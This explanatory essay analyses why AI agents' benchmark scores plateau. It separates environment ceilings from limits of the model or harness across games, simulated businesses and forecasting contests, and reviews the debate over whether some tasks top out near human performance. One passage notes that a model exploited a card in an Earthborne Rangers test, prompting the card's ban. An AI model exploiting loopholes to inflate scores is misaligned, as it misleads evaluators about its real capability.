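Several factors usually limit an agent's score at once. Suppose 20% of the dungeons in a game are unwinnable, and an agent wins 10% of its games. The environment ceiling is 80%, so unwinnable dungeons account for 20 of the 90 points the agent is missing, and its own play accounts for the other 70. Showing that a ceiling exists is much easier than showing that it explains a flat curve.

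### How to tell the causes apart

The quickest test is to look for a higher score under the same rules. A single one proves that the environment's ceiling is above the agent's plateau. If nobody has scored higher, the agent may still be below the ceiling, because everyone so far may have failed for a reason that somebody will later overcome.

In Earthborne Rangers, for example, the leading models' scores were flat in July 2026 but far below an experienced player's, so the plateau couldn't be a ceiling in the environment. Epoch AI then paid 15 people $30 an hour to play for up to 60 hours each, under conditions close to the agents'. The best player completed all 21 objectives. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI found that frontier models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best.

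Agents should be compared with the best player available, because comparison with an ordinary player can be misleading. For example, Kenny, who described GPT-6 Astra's win at NetHack, has never won the game himself. A hand-written program can also be used for comparison. In CEO-Bench, a simple program ended with more money than any agent.

A different kind of comparison gives the agent information that is normally hidden. In Minecraft, letting DeepSeek see through rock raised its success rate at finding a diamond from 32% to 86%. The difference roughly measures how much lacking that information lowers this agent's success rate. People who also couldn't see through rock did much better than 32%, so 32% isn't the best possible result under that limit.

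A researcher can also change the harness and keep the model. If the score rises a lot, the old harness was limiting the model. In Earthborne Rangers, changing the context limit changed GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points. If the score stays the same, that is weak evidence of a ceiling, because a different change might have raised it.

If many agents score close to the maximum, researchers need a harder version of the task. In Chen's Slay the Spire results, a much better model could gain less than ten percentage points at the easiest setting, but perhaps 80 or more at the hardest. Epoch AI also made its Earthborne Rangers test harder by banning the card that GPT-6 Astra had exploited.

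Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to luck. To distinguish an agent that wins 10% of its games from one that wins 20%, a researcher needs about 200 games from each. BALROG's leaderboard, which Paglieri and colleagues maintain, uses between 5 and 25 runs per task. With so few games, a curve could easily look flat even when one agent is twice as likely to win as the other. Playing more games averages out this noise, but luck still sets a ceiling on the win rate if an agent that made the best possible decisions would sometimes lose.

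Football forecasting probably has a ceiling set by the environment. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts of 104 matches using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast that gives a home win, a draw and an away win equal chances would score 0.667. The models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and no two differed significantly. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts from two hours before each match scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498.

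Two quite different methods reached the same level, as one would expect near a limit. But the models could have missed the same things the bookmakers did, and 104 matches are too few to reveal a small advantage.

Comparing models that perform differently elsewhere can also help. If their scores in the environment are close together, they may have reached a ceiling or met the same obstacle. The three models in Minecraft scored nearly the same on the fixed chain but differed widely in free play, and a stronger model got past the diamond far more often, so the three had met the same obstacle.

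Finally, somebody has to inspect the failures, because broken tasks can look like hard ones. Generality Labs audited Earthborne Rangers and found no particular flaws in the task itself, but it did find a software bug, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

### Verdicts on four environments

| Environment | What held scores down | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, before September 2026 | The agent, through both model and harness | Very high |
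| Vending-Bench 2 | Mostly the agent, with a ceiling from limited demand somewhere above | Fairly high, but low for the height of the ceiling |
| Factorio, open play | The agent | High for models of early 2025; no verdict on current ones |
| METR's earlier task suite | The environment, which had too few hard tasks | Very high |

NetHack is the clearest example of a limit of the agent. Expert win streaks show that a careful player can usually survive, and GPT-6 Astra's win shows that an AI agent can win too. The search by Ryan and colleagues also found that most dungeons can be won, taking a median of under two minutes when it succeeded. It is harder to say how much of the shortfall came from the model and how much from the harness, because several things changed at once in Astra's winning run.

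In Vending-Bench 2, the leading balance has nearly tripled since November 2025, so the early record was not a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is probably not one either, since it is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates is possible. This evidence is weaker, because no person or program has earned that much. If the leading balance kept rising by $822 a month, it would reach $63,000 in almost five years. Without the supplier's discount, the same calculation gives an estimate of $42,000, which the leading balance would reach in less than three years.

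Andon Labs could largely settle this by writing a program that reads the simulator's demand formula and chooses the best products and prices. Its balance would show how much a well-informed player could earn. A second program without access to the formula would show how much of those earnings depends on information that agents have to discover.

In Factorio's open play, the agents plateaued without automating electronic circuits, an early step that ordinary players get past. They still had technology left to develop, and open play has no maximum score, so the scoring can't have caused the plateau. Any run of finite length has some best possible output, but the agents of early 2025 were far below it. Those results don't show where today's agents would stop.

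In METR's earlier suite, by contrast, the ceiling came from the tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding much longer tasks settled the question, because the best time horizons then measured about 40 hours and the trend continued.

### How the unit changes the verdict

A rise in success from 90% to 99% can look like a small gain or a very large one. The table compares it with a rise from 50% to 59%, which is also nine percentage points.

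| Unit | From 50% to 59% | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9 | 9 |
| Failures | 18% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Odds of success | 1.4 times as high | 11 times as high |
| Elo points | 63 | 417 |
| Length of task at a given success rate, with a constant hazard | 1.3 times as long | 10.5 times as long |

The last row follows from the half-life model. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% on tasks of a fixed length divides the hazard rate by ln(0.9)/ln(0.99), or 10.5, so the agent can complete tasks 10.5 times as long with the same reliability.

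An agent's success rate must flatten as it nears 100%, even if the agent improves steadily. Suppose an agent's odds of success start at even and triple every year. Its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 2, although the agent gains 191 Elo points every year. This effect can explain a curve that bends near 100%, but a curve that levels off at 30% needs another explanation.

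An unbounded rating can mislead in the other direction. A player who goes from winning 99% of games against some opponent to winning 99.9% gains 402 Elo points but wins only nine more games in a thousand. If those extra wins matter little, the improvement is small even when the graph of ratings is steep.

A rating with no formal maximum can also have a ceiling in practice. If luck gives even the weakest opponent a 10% chance of beating anyone, the best possible player can be at most 382 Elo points above that opponent. In Hex, which involves no luck, perfect play sets the limit. A rising rating therefore shows that agents haven't reached the ceiling, but not how far away it is.

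Sports forecasting has produced a dispute of this kind. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had only about 3% less error than a simple statistical model of sports results. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares the same advantage with the benefit of knowing how good the teams were. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the markets improved on that by another 0.4, half as much. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither shows how much error a perfect forecaster could have removed.

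### The same models on one scale

A capability index makes it possible to ask whether models that are stronger in general also do better in a particular environment. Epoch AI estimates its index with the formula

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. A test whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a lower α, so it can distinguish a wider range of models, but scores change less with each small gain in capability.

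When a model scores p on a test, one more index point raises its score by roughly α × p × (1 − p). The gain is 25 times smaller at 1% or 99% than at 50%. A model can therefore improve substantially while its score barely changes if the test is much too hard or much too easy.

Epoch AI set its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Three mathematics tests give very different pictures of the same range of the index.

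| Test | GPT-4 (126) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (139) | GPT-5 (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 92% | Not listed | Not listed |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition problems | 1% | 58% | 87% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems | Not listed | 3% | 25% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 13 index points above GPT-4. It scored 57 percentage points higher on the competition problems, but could have scored at most 8 points higher on the school problems. It still scored very low on FrontierMath, so most of the visible gain there came with later models.

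There is much less data for agents. The next table shows results from tests described earlier for some of the same models, with Epoch AI's index values in brackets. The ranges cover different versions of a model or different amounts of reasoning.

| Environment | Results | Relation to the index |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (136–139): 59 minutes; GPT-5 (150): 137 minutes | Rising |
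| Running total, steps in one turn | Claude-4 Sonnet (136–140): 432; Gemini 2.5 Pro (146): 120; Grok 4 (146): 384; GPT-5 (150): 2,176 | Steep at the top, irregular below |
| NetHack, average progress | GPT-4o (128–129): 0.4%; Gemini 1.5 Pro (126–132): 0.5%; o1-preview (135): 1.6%; o1-mini (135–137): 0.4% | Flat and close to zero |
| First Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130–134): $2,218; o3-mini (139–140): $907 | None visible |

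No row has more than four models, which is too few to measure a slope, so these patterns still need checking. The two software results imply that the time horizon doubles every 9 to 11 index points, while Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 points when it launched the index. The 9-to-11-point figure would change with a different pair of models, or with METR's later estimate for GPT-5, which gave a longer time horizon.

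The flat NetHack row is what the formula predicts for a test far too hard for the models of 2024. It can't reflect a ceiling in the environment, since later models scored much higher. In Vending-Bench, the model with the higher index value earned less, but each average comes from only five runs, and Sonnet's runs differed by thousands of dollars. The index may also not measure something needed to run the business. For Factorio's open play, even a rough comparison would include only models from early 2025.

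Scores measured in money cause an extra problem. The formula needs a score between 0 and 1, so a dollar balance must first be divided by an assumed ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's balance in Vending-Bench 2 scores 25% if the ceiling is $63,000 and 37% if it is $42,000. The choice of ceiling would therefore partly determine the shape of the curve that was supposed to reveal the ceiling.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. However, a pair of benchmarks could have as few as five models in common. If two benchmarks ranked five models at random, their correlation would be at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

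Epoch AI also warns that correlations are higher when the tested models span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The index correlates with the benchmarks partly because Epoch AI calculates it from them. A high correlation over several years can therefore exist alongside little or no correlation among the current leading models, where a new ceiling would first appear.

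### Whether some tasks have a ceiling near human performance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for such ceilings in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They think AI can surpass people as completely as it has in chess at only a few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, they argue, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and trained people already perform close to that limit. They give two examples, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either. They are especially confident that this will hold for teams of people using simple automated tools.

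In *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue instead that there is no ceiling at human level. They point out that once computers can do a task at all, they usually become much faster and better at it than people. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

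That is good evidence that human ability isn't a natural stopping point, but weaker evidence about elections and wars, because Go involves no luck and a program can play itself millions of times. Nobody can rerun an election to see whether a 60% forecast was better than a 70% one.

Forecasting is a useful test because Narayanan and Kapoor made a definite prediction about it. The forecasting site Metaculus pits a team of the ten best AI forecasting agents against ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the agents lost by 9 to 20 points per question in the four contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual agent.

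The agents have clearly improved a great deal, but it's too soon to say whether they have stopped improving. Both theories predict that the gap between the agents and the professionals will close. They differ on what happens afterwards, and only two contests have been held since the gap nearly closed. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the agents could be around 6 points better or worse than the professionals.

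The professionals may also improve as AI does, since top human forecasters already use it for research and analysis, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. If better models help both the AI forecasters and the professionals, the gap between them could stay near zero while everyone's forecasts improve. To detect a ceiling, Metaculus would also need to compare accuracy with a fixed standard, such as old forecasts on the same questions.

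De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the agents are not close to their ceiling. Some can't read web pages that people can read, which is a harness problem and probably easy to fix. They can also be too confident and miss connections. But fixing these faults might raise accuracy only slightly, so they don't show how much the agents can still improve.

Alexander tries to estimate how much AI can still improve at forecasting. On his version of the Metaculus scale, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. By comparing the possible gains with past advances in forecasting and chess, he gets three estimates of the limit for AI, at 56, 65 and 85. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

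The highest of the three estimates comes from chess. When computers first beat the world champion, a handicap of one pawn restored the human advantage. Computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander assumes that top forecasters are similarly far from perfect, but he has no direct evidence for this, and he describes much of the arithmetic as rough guesswork.

Even these gains look modest as probabilities. Alexander considers a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. Forecasters at his three limits would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Narayanan and Kapoor might reasonably see no meaningful advantage in four percentage points. But a trader who won even-odds bets 54% of the time would earn an average of 8 cents per dollar bet, which is a lot over hundreds of bets.

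Profits can also level off while forecasting skill keeps improving. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says a company founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the market had a limited amount of easy money and rival agents had begun to compete for it. A graph of the AI's wealth would flatten because of limits in the market, as a graph of a vending machine's sales would.

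For football, where models and bookmakers score about the same, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that little room remains for improvement. Geopolitics seems to leave more. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. Professionals on Metaculus beat that strategy by 0.13, so its questions are much more predictable. This shows that skill matters more in geopolitics, but not that there is much room to improve on human forecasters.

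None of these results test persuasion. In NetHack, Factorio and the simulated businesses, agents levelled off far below people, so those plateaus can't support the claim that there is a ceiling near human level. They don't refute it either, because Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI had already reached the limit on every task.

The scoring can also create a ceiling at human level. The best person in Earthborne Rangers completed every objective, so no agent can score higher. In NetHack, expert players win most of their games, which leaves little room for a higher win rate. An agent that won just as often in a tenth of the time would be much more useful, but the win rate would not reflect that.

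By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were emphasising a different limit, how fast people and organisations can change. They expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

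That result points to a limit of the agents. People regularly write papers that reviewers accept, so the task's ceiling must be higher than the agents reached. Kapoor and colleagues say that agents cannot "yet" do such research, and they plan to repeat the test with better models and harnesses. Slow organisations can put a separate ceiling on an agent's effect. A company that takes a year to approve a new product may gain little from an agent that designs it in a day, though new procedures could raise that ceiling.

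Alexander expects forecasting contests to give a good idea of which side is right within a year, and a decisive answer within two. That is plausible if AI pulls far ahead, but a small lead would take much longer to confirm. Given the variation in the summer contest, Metaculus would need about nine times as many questions to have a good chance of detecting a true lead of three points.
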